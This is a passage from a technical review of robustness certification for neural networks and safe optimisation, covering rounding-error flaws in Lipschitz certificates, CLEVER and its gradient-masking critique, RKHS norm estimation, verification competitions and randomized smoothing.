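Rounding matters because a network computed with rounded arithmetic is not a Lipschitz function. Near one million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart. A program that adds 1,000,000 to its input and then subtracts it returns 0 when the input is 0.0312 and 0.0625 when the input is 0.0313. The exact function has slope 1, but the program's output jumps by 0.0625 between inputs that can be almost arbitrarily close.

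Murray searched for cases in which this jump makes the verified certifier issue a false certificate. For three ordinarily trained image networks, the search found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and none for test images at the standard radii. Murray then deliberately changed the digit network's weights, adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. The Lipschitz constants stayed the same, and test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but for 24 of them the search found another image within that radius that the running network classified differently. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued. This is mainly a risk for people who download a network from a stranger, rather than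 those who certify their own.

Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and adds an allowance for rounding. Writing m for the computed lead over a rival class and L for a bound on how fast that lead can change, the certificate requires

m − L · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ limits the rounding error in the lead at the input itself, and E₂ does so for every input within ε. The proof needs both because the Lipschitz inequality applies only to the real-number network, so the proof must convert the running program's lead to that network's lead and back. Murray also tightens E₁ and E₂ by running the network once in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference. The table gives the percentage of test images certified.

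| Network | Radius | Real-number certificate | With rounding allowance | Allowance tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses so much because rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and its inputs are about 200 times as long as the radius. A network of the same architecture for handwritten characters, whose inputs are 35 times as long as the radius, loses about one percentage point. The new certifier rejected all the false certificates from the search and takes a few milliseconds per input. Running Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, with an allowance for its own rounding errors, cut the preparation time for the CIFAR-10 network from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds.

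No single program combines all these assurances yet. Tobler and colleagues verified their code but not the network's arithmetic. Murray proved the theory for that arithmetic in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier that produced the table is unverified Python. It also handles only fully connected ReLU networks, so it cannot check LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Murray's bounds become useless once a layer's number of inputs times the relative rounding error reaches 1. If a network rounds every operation to bfloat16, this happens at 256 inputs. The largest LipNeXt has layers 5,792 wide.

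## The view that the constant can be estimated from samples

On this view, users should estimate the constant from samples of the target function. Their knowledge of a machine rarely includes a value for the constant, and an unknown function has no weights to inspect. An estimate can also rise as evidence comes in, whereas a stated bound that is too small stays too small regardless of the evidence.

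Samples alone give only a lower bound on the constant, so every estimator adds something to the observed data, and its guarantee depends on the assumption that justifies the addition.

### The largest slope and a safety factor

The simplest estimator finds the steepest slope between any two samples,

max |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)| / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

and multiplies it by a safety factor r greater than 1, a rule known from Strongin's work on global optimisation. Take sin(2πx) on the interval from 0 to 1, whose Lipschitz constant is 2π, or about 6.28. With a sample every 0.25, the steepest observed slope is 4. A factor of 1.5 gives 6, which is too small, and a factor of 2 gives 8, which is valid. The estimate is an upper bound exactly when the true constant is at most r times the steepest slope seen, and the samples do not show which r is large enough.

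Noise can make the observed slope larger than the true Lipschitz constant. If readings can be off by 0.05, two readings of a constant function taken 0.01 apart can differ by 0.1, which gives an apparent slope of 10. Subtracting the largest possible noise difference from the observed difference before dividing by the distance restores a valid lower bound on the constant, but close pairs then add little information.

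A limit on curvature can replace the arbitrary safety factor. Suppose the slope changes by at most H per unit of distance. In one dimension, the observed slope between neighbouring samples equals the true slope somewhere between them, so with spacing s the constant is at most the steepest observed slope plus H·s. For the sine, H is 4π², about 39.5. A spacing of 0.1 gives a bound of 5.88 + 3.95 = 9.83, and a spacing of 0.01 gives 6.67. The bound is guaranteed, but the user has to know H, which is also a smoothness constant.

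The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Huang, Roberts and Calliess analysed this dependence in 2023. A grid with spacing 0.1 has about ten points on a unit interval, a million for six controller settings and ten billion for ten settings. For a CIFAR-10 image, trying only two values for each of the 3,072 numbers would take around 10⁹²⁵ samples.

### Extreme-value estimates and CLEVER

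Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate a maximum that nobody has observed. Draw samples in batches and keep the largest value from each batch. If the distribution of these maxima settles down as the batches grow, after suitable shifting and scaling, it must belong to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end:

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, and 1 from a upwards.

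Fitting this curve to the batch maxima gives an estimate of the end-point a. Suppose the slopes at random inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. In batches of 100, the largest slope averages 9.90 with a standard deviation of 0.10. For this distribution, the end-point lies about one standard deviation above the average maximum, so the estimate is about 10 even if no sampled slope reached 10.

Wood and Zhang applied the idea in 1996 to slopes between pairs of points, for functions of one variable. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, adapted it to image classifiers under the name CLEVER. Although the network itself is available in this setting, bounds for large networks were either useless or infeasible to compute, and an estimate was expected to give a value of realistic size. The procedure for an image x₀ with predicted class c and rival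 class j is as follows.

1. Let g be the score of c minus the score of j. The certificate needs the local Lipschitz constant of g, which is the largest length of its gradient within distance R of x₀.
2. Draw 1,024 random points from that ball, compute the gradient at each by backpropagation and keep the greatest length. Repeat this for 500 batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and take its end-point a as the constant.
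4. Return the smaller of g(x₀)/a and R. For an attack that may aim at any class, take the smallest result over all rivals.

In many dimensions, sampling gradients works better than sampling slopes between pairs of points, because two random points rarely differ in the steepest direction. For a linear function of 3,072 inputs with a gradient of length 1, the slope between two random points is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.018, while a single gradient gives the correct constant of 1. When Weng and colleagues tried the method of Wood and Zhang on networks, it gave constants that were far too small and radii that were far too large. Gradients are available only where a program computes the function, so they can't be sampled from an unknown physical system.

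If the estimate a were the true constant, the guarantee would be the ordinary margin certificate. Using the estimate also assumes that the fitted curve describes the largest gradients as accurately as it describes the sampled ones. Weng and colleagues supported this assumption with a goodness-of-fit test, which rejected the reverse Weibull distribution for almost none of the images. But the test uses only the sampled gradients. If the function is very steep on a millionth of the ball's volume, there is a 60% chance that all 512,000 samples miss that part, and the sampled gradients may still fit the curve perfectly.

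In high dimensions, a millionth of the volume can contain most of the region that matters. The experiments use 3,072 input dimensions and a ball of radius R = 5 around the image. Less than a millionth of that ball's volume lies within 4.97 of the image, so almost all points drawn uniformly fall in a thin outer shell, far from the distances of around 0.2 at which attacks in the same study changed predictions.

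Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong method at the time. A valid certified radius cannot exceed the size of any successful perturbation. The table gives average Euclidean distances when the attack targets the runner-up class.

| Network | Successful attack | CLEVER | Wood and Zhang's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.128 | 1.383 | 7.853 |
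| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.262 | 0.599 | 4.949 |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 0.188 | 0.123 | 2.195 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.134 | not tested |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.234 | not tested |

For the two networks with one hidden layer, the average score is larger than the average distance of a successful attack, so the supposed safe radius must have contained adversarial examples for some images. Similar failures occurred on larger networks, although the averages don't show them. On Inception-v3 the score exceeded the attack distance for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, and on ResNet-50 for 1% to 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was usually small. That may be good enough for ranking networks by robustness, but a certified radius must never exceed the distance to an adversarial example.

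### The dispute over masked gradients

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER can fail completely. His example places a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, rounding each pixel value up to the next of 255 levels. The network classifies almost as before and remains as easy to fool. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero, as it would for a constant function.

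CLEVER is claimed to work only for Lipschitz functions, and a staircase function is not Lipschitz, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz. Narrowing the ramps makes it as unlikely as desired that a sample lands on one. With a single input and ramps that cover a billionth of the interval, there is a 99.95% chance that 512,000 samples all miss the ramps, even though the slope there is a billion times that of the original function.

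Similar flat stretches can arise unintentionally. A sigmoid neuron with a large input has a gradient so small that the computer may round it to zero. Goodfellow, who sums up his criticism as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound," also objects that CLEVER gives no warning in such cases, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the method is for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can work around the staircase function that rounds the input. Since the rounded image is close to the original, the designer can pass each random point through the staircase and use the gradient of the network behind it, as if the staircase had slope 1. CLEVER also uses the raw class scores, which avoids saturation in the final layer.

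The test used a 121-layer ImageNet network and 100 images. For the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without transformation, 0.102 when the colours were reduced to three bits per channel and 0.115 after JPEG compression. The transformations no longer raised the score, which is the correct result because they add no real robustness.

The reply deals with masks that the designer recognises, but the method can still fail silently if nobody notices that gradients are missing. The workaround also estimates the constant of a different function, the network without its staircase, so the result is not a Lipschitz constant of the system in use. Neither paper bounds how far the fitted end-point can fall below the true maximum.

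The same reply extended CLEVER to second derivatives. If b is the length of the gradient at the image itself and a is the greatest curvature in the ball, the certified radius is the smaller of R and

(−b + √(b² + 2a·g(x₀))) / a.

The gradient b is now exact, and only the curvature a must be estimated with an extreme-value fit, which still relies on the assumption about unseen maxima. With g(x₀) = 1, b = 1 and a = 0.5, the radius is 0.83. In tests on a small CIFAR-10 network, the two versions gave similar averages for the runner-up class, 0.024 and 0.026.

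*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which offers CLEVER as a ready-made metric, describes the result as an estimate, a more cautious term than "bound". *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) likewise presents CLEVER as a way to estimate the local constant from sampled gradients.

### Simulating functions that fit the data

Slopes do not help estimate the RKHS norm, because a bound on the slope of a very smooth function hardly restricts its norm. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) therefore estimate the norm by simulation in *PACSBO*. They generate many random functions that agree with the measurements, compute each one's norm in closed form, and use these norms to judge how large the unknown function's norm might be.

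Each simulated function is a weighted sum of kernel functions. Some are centered at the sampled inputs, with weights that make the sum reproduce the measurements up to noise. The others are centered at random points, with weights drawn uniformly from −ᾱ to ᾱ. The user chooses ᾱ and the total number of kernel functions, N.

PACSBO requires B to be at least the average of q simulated norms plus a margin,

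w = √( ln(2/δ) · (largest possible norm − smallest possible norm)² / (2q) ).

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value, ensures that this sum is at least the expected simulated norm with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that the expected simulated norm is at least as large as the true norm. In an example with a true norm of 1 and 5,000 simulations, the required value of B was 5.71 with five samples, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50.

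A later paper by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, uses a high quantile of the simulated norms instead of their average. It relies on the scenario approach, a technique from control engineering for meeting a requirement that varies at random. One draws m cases, discards the r most demanding ones and satisfies the rest. The method sorts the m simulated norms, discards the r largest and takes the largest remaining norm as B. The number r is the greatest for which

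Σᵢ₌₀ʳ C(m, i) γⁱ (1 − γ)^(m−i) ≤ κ,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of m. With confidence 1 − κ in the simulated draws, B is then at least as large as the true norm with probability 1 − γ. The experiments used m = 1,000, γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01. This allows the method to discard about 78 norms, so B is roughly the 92nd percentile. A neural network trained on artificial functions also predicts the norm, and its prediction can raise B but is not part of the guarantee.

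Setting γ = 0.1 allows the bound a 10% chance of failing, which is high for a safety method. Combined with a 1% allowance for measurement noise, the stated guarantee is that all experiments in a run are safe with probability 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. The step from one iteration to a whole run is also doubtful. In the proof, B never rises from one iteration to the next, so it is always the smallest bound so far. If two bounds each fail in a tenth of cases, and the cases do not overlap, the smaller of the two fails in a fifth. The theorem for a single iteration does not rule this out.

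### Results in simulation and on a pendulum

Tokmak and colleagues tested the quantile method on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10. It underestimated the norm for two of them (1%), far below the 10% it allows. However, the test functions were random sums of kernel bumps, so they resembled the simulated ones.

On an artificial function of norm 5, SafeOpt was too cautious to find the best input in the available time when given a bound of 25, and it tried unsafe inputs when given a bound of 1. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. It also stayed safe and improved performance on six simulated control tasks with one to eight adjustable parameters, including a lunar lander in wind and a walking four-legged robot.

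The hardware test used a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm must keep upright. The algorithm tuned two controller settings, starting from one combination of values known to be safe, and improved the controller over 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment. The 2024 version took 15 samples on similar equipment, also without a failure. These results show that the methods run on a real machine and are not too cautious to be useful. They provide little evidence about the failure rate, because the guarantee concerns whole runs and allows about one run in ten to fail.

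In one experiment with PACSBO, Tokmak and colleagues deliberately set ᾱ to 0.04, which made the simulated norms much smaller than the true norm of 2. SafeOpt with a comparable bound of 0.4 sampled unsafely, but PACSBO did not. However, the theorem's assumption was false in this experiment, and they acknowledge that its guarantee would mean little with such a small ᾱ. An accurate prediction from the neural network can still keep the search safe then, but no theorem covers that prediction.

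### Is the true function one of the simulated ones?

The quantile method assumes that the true norm and the simulated norms are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Under that assumption, the true norm is unlikely to fall among the highest few per cent, and the argument hardly needs kernels. If the true function comes from a different source, the rank of its norm among the simulated norms has no particular meaning.

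Physics determines how a pendulum responds to its controller settings; the response is not drawn from a generator of random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that assuming that it is implies access to nature's own distribution, that the simulation imposes a prior on the function, and that this essentially places the method in the Bayesian setting. SafeOpt's confidence bands, by contrast, were meant for a fixed, unknown function.

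How strong this prior is can be calculated. Before any data constrain them, the N weights are independent with mean zero and variance ᾱ²/3. For a kernel with unit variance, the average squared norm of a simulated function is therefore

N · ᾱ² / 3.

The main experiments use 500 bumps and ᾱ = 1, which gives a typical norm of √(500/3), or about 13. Tokmak and colleagues point out that norms of up to 500 are possible, but the norm reaches 500 only if all the bumps have full weight and sit in the same place. A true function with norm 100 is therefore allowed, but the simulations contain practically none. With N = 100 and ᾱ = 1, as in PACSBO, a typical norm is 5.8, close to the 5.71 that the method required after five samples. When data are scarce, choosing N and ᾱ is thus much like choosing B, though less explicitly.

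Tokmak and colleagues answer that a stated bound on the norm is also an assumption about the unknown function, and that their own assumption can be updated with data. This is an advantage because, with noise-free data, every simulated function passes through the samples, so its norm is at least ‖s‖ and B is never low enough to contradict the data. A user of PACSBO who starts with a poor guess can recover as samples accumulate. But the data correct the prior only where there are samples. If a function is smooth near the first samples and rough elsewhere, those samples do not reveal the roughness.

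### Extrapolating the norm of the interpolant

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the RKHS norm without random functions, by extrapolating the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant, which rises towards the true norm as samples become denser. They derive the growth law for this extrapolation from recent theorems on kernel interpolation, whereas earlier work had guessed it.

The fill distance h, the greatest distance from any point of the domain to its nearest sample, measures how dense the samples are. As in the derivation of the interpolation error bound, ‖f‖² − ‖s‖² = ‖f − s‖².

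The theorems cover kernels of finite smoothness, such as the Matérn family, whose functions have only a limited number of derivatives. If f is somewhat smoother than the RKHS requires, the missing part ‖f − s‖ shrinks at least as fast as a power of h. The converse also holds, so the speed of convergence indicates how smooth f is. Approximation theorists call the faster convergence of smoother functions superconvergence.

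Algorithm 1 computes ‖s‖² for a series of ever denser samples and fits the curve

‖s‖² ≈ c − c′ · h^β.

The estimated norm is the square root of c, the value at which the curve levels off. Suppose the interpolants have squared norms of 21, 23 and 24 at fill distances h of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Each halving of h halves the remaining gain, so β = 1, c = 25 and the estimated norm is 5. The last interpolant has norm 4.90.

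Algorithm 2 aims at an upper bound. It requires each set of samples to contain the one before. The successive changes in the interpolant are then orthogonal, and their squared norms add up:

‖f‖² = ‖s₀‖² + ‖s₁ − s₀‖² + ‖s₂ − s₁‖² + …

The algorithm fits a power of h to the observed changes and uses the fitted curve to sum the infinite series. In the example, the squared changes are 2, 1, ½ and so on, which add up to 4, so the result is again 21 + 4 = 25. Real data do not follow the fitted curve exactly, and because a least-squares fit passes through the middle of the points, later terms may lie above it.

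Wenzel and colleagues tried both algorithms on nine test functions, with up to 513 samples in one dimension and 6,561 in two. For one-dimensional functions, they could compare the results with norms calculated by hand. Matérn 0 is the roughest of the three kernels and Matérn 2 is the smoothest.

| Function | Kernel | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | True norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(2πx) | Matérn 0 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 | 4.49880 |
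| sin(2πx) | Matérn 1 | 21.18989 | 21.28833 | 21.19207 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn 2 | 64.73353 | 65.03068 | 64.68946 |
| (x² − 1)² | Matérn 2 | 7.30864 | 7.31385 | 7.30122 |

All these values are within 1% of the truth. Prior knowledge alone could not be expected to come nearly as close, since the same sine wave has a norm of 4.5, 21 or 65 depending on the kernel. According to the text, Algorithm 2 always gave an upper bound, but the first row is an exception. The shortfall of 0.00007 is harmless in practice, but it confirms that the result is an estimate.

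Algorithm 1 was also applied to a chemical reactor controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. The aim was to replace the controller with a kernel interpolant, which is faster to evaluate. The estimated norm was 45.96. With this value, the error bound for an interpolant built from 50 random samples held at all 10,000 grid points checked. This result is encouraging but cannot confirm the norm, because most functions stay well inside the bound and would do so even if the estimate were somewhat too small.

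### What the extrapolation leaves open

The theorems bound the missing part by C times a power of h, where C is a constant that depends on the function. They don't give a value for C, so the algorithms fit one to the samples. This works only if the samples are already dense enough for the power law to hold.

A small ripple shows what can go wrong. For the Matérn 0 kernel on the interval from −1 to 1, the squared norm is

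½ (f(−1)² + f(1)²) + ½ ∫ (f(x)² + f′(x)²) dx.

For sin(2πx) this gives 20.24, and the norm is 4.50, as in the table. Adding the ripple 0.01 · sin(512πx) raises the true norm to 12.2. The ripple is exactly zero at 513 equally spaced points, so both algorithms return the same values as before. The new function still has derivatives of every order, so the smoothness assumption does not exclude it. Excluding it would require a limit on C, which the user would again have to know.

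Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms are partly heuristic and compare them with the normal approximation in statistics, where an exact theorem about infinitely many observations justifies a calculation with finitely many. They also list practical restrictions. The samples must be noise-free and safe to take, and they must form a dense grid, which limits the method to a few dimensions. The squared exponential kernel is excluded because the matching theorems do not exist for it. Approximations of a function that belongs to the RKHS but is no smoother may converge more slowly than any power of h, in which case there is no rate to extrapolate.

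### Sampling safely before the constant is known

Estimating the constant from samples can require measurements whose safety depends on the constant. In the earlier example of Lipschitz interpolation, measuring at distance 0.7 was safe if the constant was 2 but possibly unsafe if it was 4. Before taking that measurement to find out which value is correct, a user must already know that it is safe, which is what the constant was supposed to determine.

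Sampling to estimate the constant is safe for CLEVER, because evaluating a network on an unusual image does no harm. It is also safe for the reactor controller, because a computer can calculate the controller's output for any state without running the reactor. Wenzel and colleagues explicitly assume this kind of access. Safe Bayesian optimisation lacks it, because every sample is an experiment on the machine.

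Samples that are safe to take also tend to miss the function's roughest behaviour, which Tokmak and colleagues expect in the unsafe region. Their example is a system that multiplies its state by a number a at every step. With a = 0.9999 the state slowly dies away, and with a = 1.0001 it grows without limit. After 100,000 steps, a starting value of 1 has become 0.00005 in the first case and about 22,000 in the second. Sampling only stable values of a would make the function seem much smoother than it is.

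The proposed remedy is to estimate a separate norm for each small cube around the existing samples, since a search that never enters the unsafe region doesn't need the norm there. This makes the search less cautious and allows a finer grid within each cube. But every cube contains untested inputs, and the search expands by moving to them. The pendulum run started with only one safe setting to learn from, so the simulated norms depended almost entirely on the chosen number of bumps and the range of their weights.

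## The view that guarantees should not depend on an assumed constant

For an unknown function, nearly every method so far needs a smoothness constant that the user must assume, either directly or through another assumption about the function. Some researchers look for guarantees that don't depend on an assumed constant. When the network is known, one can bound its scores over a region directly, or replace the network with an averaged version whose smoothness follows from the averaging. When the function is unknown, one can limit how often failures happen instead of ruling them out. These guarantees still rely on assumptions about the software, the random sampling or the source of the inputs.

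### Bounding the scores directly

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a region of inputs and tries to prove a stated property for every input in the region. For a classifier, the property is usually that the predicted class keeps its lead. Suppose a network has one input x, and the lead of the predicted class is

g(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The user wants to know whether the lead is positive for every x from −1 to 1. It is, because the lead equals 0.1 up to x = 0, rises to 0.6 at x = 0.5 and stays there. A verifier has to prove this without trying every input.

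The simplest form of bound propagation passes intervals through the network. The first neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's input lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The lead is therefore at least 0.1 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.4, which is too low to certify the prediction. This worst case cannot occur, because the first neuron outputs 0 only when x ≤ 0 and the second outputs 0.5 only when x = 1.

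Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. Over an interval in which a neuron can be on or off, its output lies below the straight line that joins its two end values, and above any line s·z, where z is the neuron's input and s is a slope between 0 and 1. Here the second neuron is at most 0.25(x + 1) and the first is at least s·x, so

g(x) ≥ −0.15 + (s − 0.25)·x.

The best choice is s = 0.25, which gives −0.15. This is tighter than −0.4, but still not a proof.

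Branch and bound then splits the problem at x = 0, where the first neuron switches. For x ≤ 0, both neurons are off and the lead is exactly 0.1. For x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x, and the second can now be bounded above by 0.5x because its input range is smaller. The lead is then at least 0.1 + 0.5x, so it is positive on both halves, which completes the proof.

If a branch stays undecided, the verifier splits it again. When it finds an input with a negative lead, it returns that input as a counterexample. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always ends in a proof or a counterexample. The difficulty is again the number of on-off combinations. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and co-workers that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and conclude that it cannot be used in real time on networks of interesting size. An incomplete verifier stops after the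 linear bounds and may return "unknown".

In the example, the steepest slope of g is 1 and the lead at x = 0 is 0.1, so even the exact local Lipschitz constant certifies a radius of only 0.1, compared with 1 for the branch-and-bound verifier. The Lipschitz certificate is weaker because the constant limits the size of a change but not its direction, and near x = 0 the lead can only stay the same or rise.

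A verifier checks whether a function is robust within one stated radius, whereas a Lipschitz certificate returns a radius. Brau and colleagues note that a complete verifier could also find the radius by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Ten calls to the verifier narrow the range by a factor of about a thousand, but each call may be slow.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition, in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%). It combines linear bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch and bound, and finds slopes like s above by gradient ascent. The table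 gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
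| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole main track | 100–138 million | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

In the original work, the collision-avoidance problems each took between seconds and days to solve, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

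The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved, even though no pixel value could change by more than 1/255. The shares also do not describe ordinary images, because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude images that simple bound propagation could already verify.

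One of the benchmarks came from a larger test in which its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks trained to make verification easier. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 still had no answer after 1,000 seconds, and those runs took about 35 days of computing in total. For the better of the two CIFAR-10 networks at the smaller radius, where every pixel value may change by up to 2/255, the verifier proved that 66.0% of the images were both correctly classified and robust. The network's accuracy on unperturbed images was 83.5%.

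A verifier needs no smoothness assumption because it works from the network's weights, but the user must trust the software. Competition organisers penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

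The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108 problems without a penalty. That record is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the code is correct. A better remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require tools to output proofs that others can check. Rounding is also a concern, because many verification algorithms implicitly assume real arithmetic. Murray produced false certificates for a Lipschitz certifier, and similar false certificates could occur here.

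With images, each proof covers one region around a single picture, so every new picture needs another run of the verifier. When a function has only a few input variables, one region can cover every input of interest. The controllers in the table have two to six state variables, and the verifier checks their safety certificates over the whole bounded state space, so it does not need the grid of samples or the two Lipschitz constants that Mulagaleti and Del Prete used.

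However, the verifier then needs the controlled system as a network or formula. Another benchmark in the competition represents a drone with a small network trained to imitate its motion, and α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems. Those proofs are about this network, so a guarantee about the drone would also need a bound on its error.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes the classifier smooth instead of measuring how smooth it is. Cohen and co-workers gave the method its standard form in 2019. The base network classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base network predicts most often.

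Suppose a base network outputs class A for every positive number and class B otherwise. Its output jumps at zero, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. If we add zero-mean Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an input x, the network outputs class A with probability Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The maximum slope of this probability as a function of x is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.80 for σ = 0.5.

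Let p(x) be the probability that the base network assigns class A to a copy of x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. As x moves in some direction, p changes at a rate equal to the average of h·z/σ, where h is 1 if the noisy copy receives class A and 0 if not, and z is the noise in that direction, in standard deviations. For a given value of p, this average is largest when the copies in class A are exactly those with the largest z, which happens if the boundary between the classes is a flat plane perpendicular to the direction of movement. The rate is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution function. No base network can give a steeper slope than this.

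The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). By the chain rule, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) therefore changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so it has Lipschitz constant 1/σ whatever the base network is. Class A keeps its majority as long as p stays above 1/2, which is where Φ⁻¹(p) is zero. The certified radius is therefore

σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. Using only the slope limit of 0.80 for p itself would give a radius of (0.99 − 0.5)/0.80, or about 0.61.

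The certificate still uses a smoothness constant, but the user knows its value because it follows from the chosen noise. Goodfellow's staircase made CLEVER fail because all the sampled gradients were zero. It causes no difficulty for smoothing, which uses only the predicted classes. More noise makes the constant smaller but the images harder to classify. If doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers p from 0.99 to 0.85, the radius falls from 1.16 to 1.04.

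Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound on p, estimated from the votes. If all n copies receive class A, then p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence, because a unanimous vote would have less than a 0.1% chance if p were any smaller. The table uses σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies | Votes for the top class | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
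|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.976 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

In the second row, 99% of the copies agree, but the radius is 0.99 rather than 1.16 because the true p could be lower than the observed share. Large radii require many copies. Between the last two rows, a hundred times as many copies increase the radius by only about half.

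Hu and colleagues, who work on the rival Lipschitz-bounded networks, say that certifying each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes. They also object that some certificates will be false. A failure rate of 0.1% allows an average of up to ten false certificates among 10,000 images, and they consider any uncertainty of this kind unacceptable where security is critical.

The objection about false certificates is weaker than the one about computation, because the user chooses the failure rate and can lower it with little loss of radius. With a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies, reducing the allowed rate from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82, and doubling the number of copies restores it. The randomness here comes from noise that the user generates, whereas the 10% failure allowance in the quantile method of Tokmak and colleagues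 was meaningful only if the unknown function resembled the simulated ones.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. The base network may still change its prediction after a tiny perturbation, so a user who certifies with smoothing but deploys the base network has no guarantee. The deployed system has to take the majority vote over noisy copies of every input.

### Accuracy and cost of smoothed classifiers

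Randomized smoothing gives valid certificates for any base network, but they are useless if the network cannot classify noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists earlier results for CIFAR-10 that measure a perturbation by the sum of its absolute changes. With uniform noise, which suits this norm, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 69.8% when the base network had trained on noisy images and 10.2% when it had not. Guessing among the ten classes would achieve about 10%. At radius 3, the noise-trained network reached 29.2%.

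Removing most of the noise first can also help the base network. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, cleans each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The certificate remains valid because the diffusion model and the classifier together count as the base network. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that at larger radii the diffusion model misestimates the noise and produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier to handle such images raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at radius 1.25. Digits are an easy test, so the gain does not show how much the method would help on photographs.

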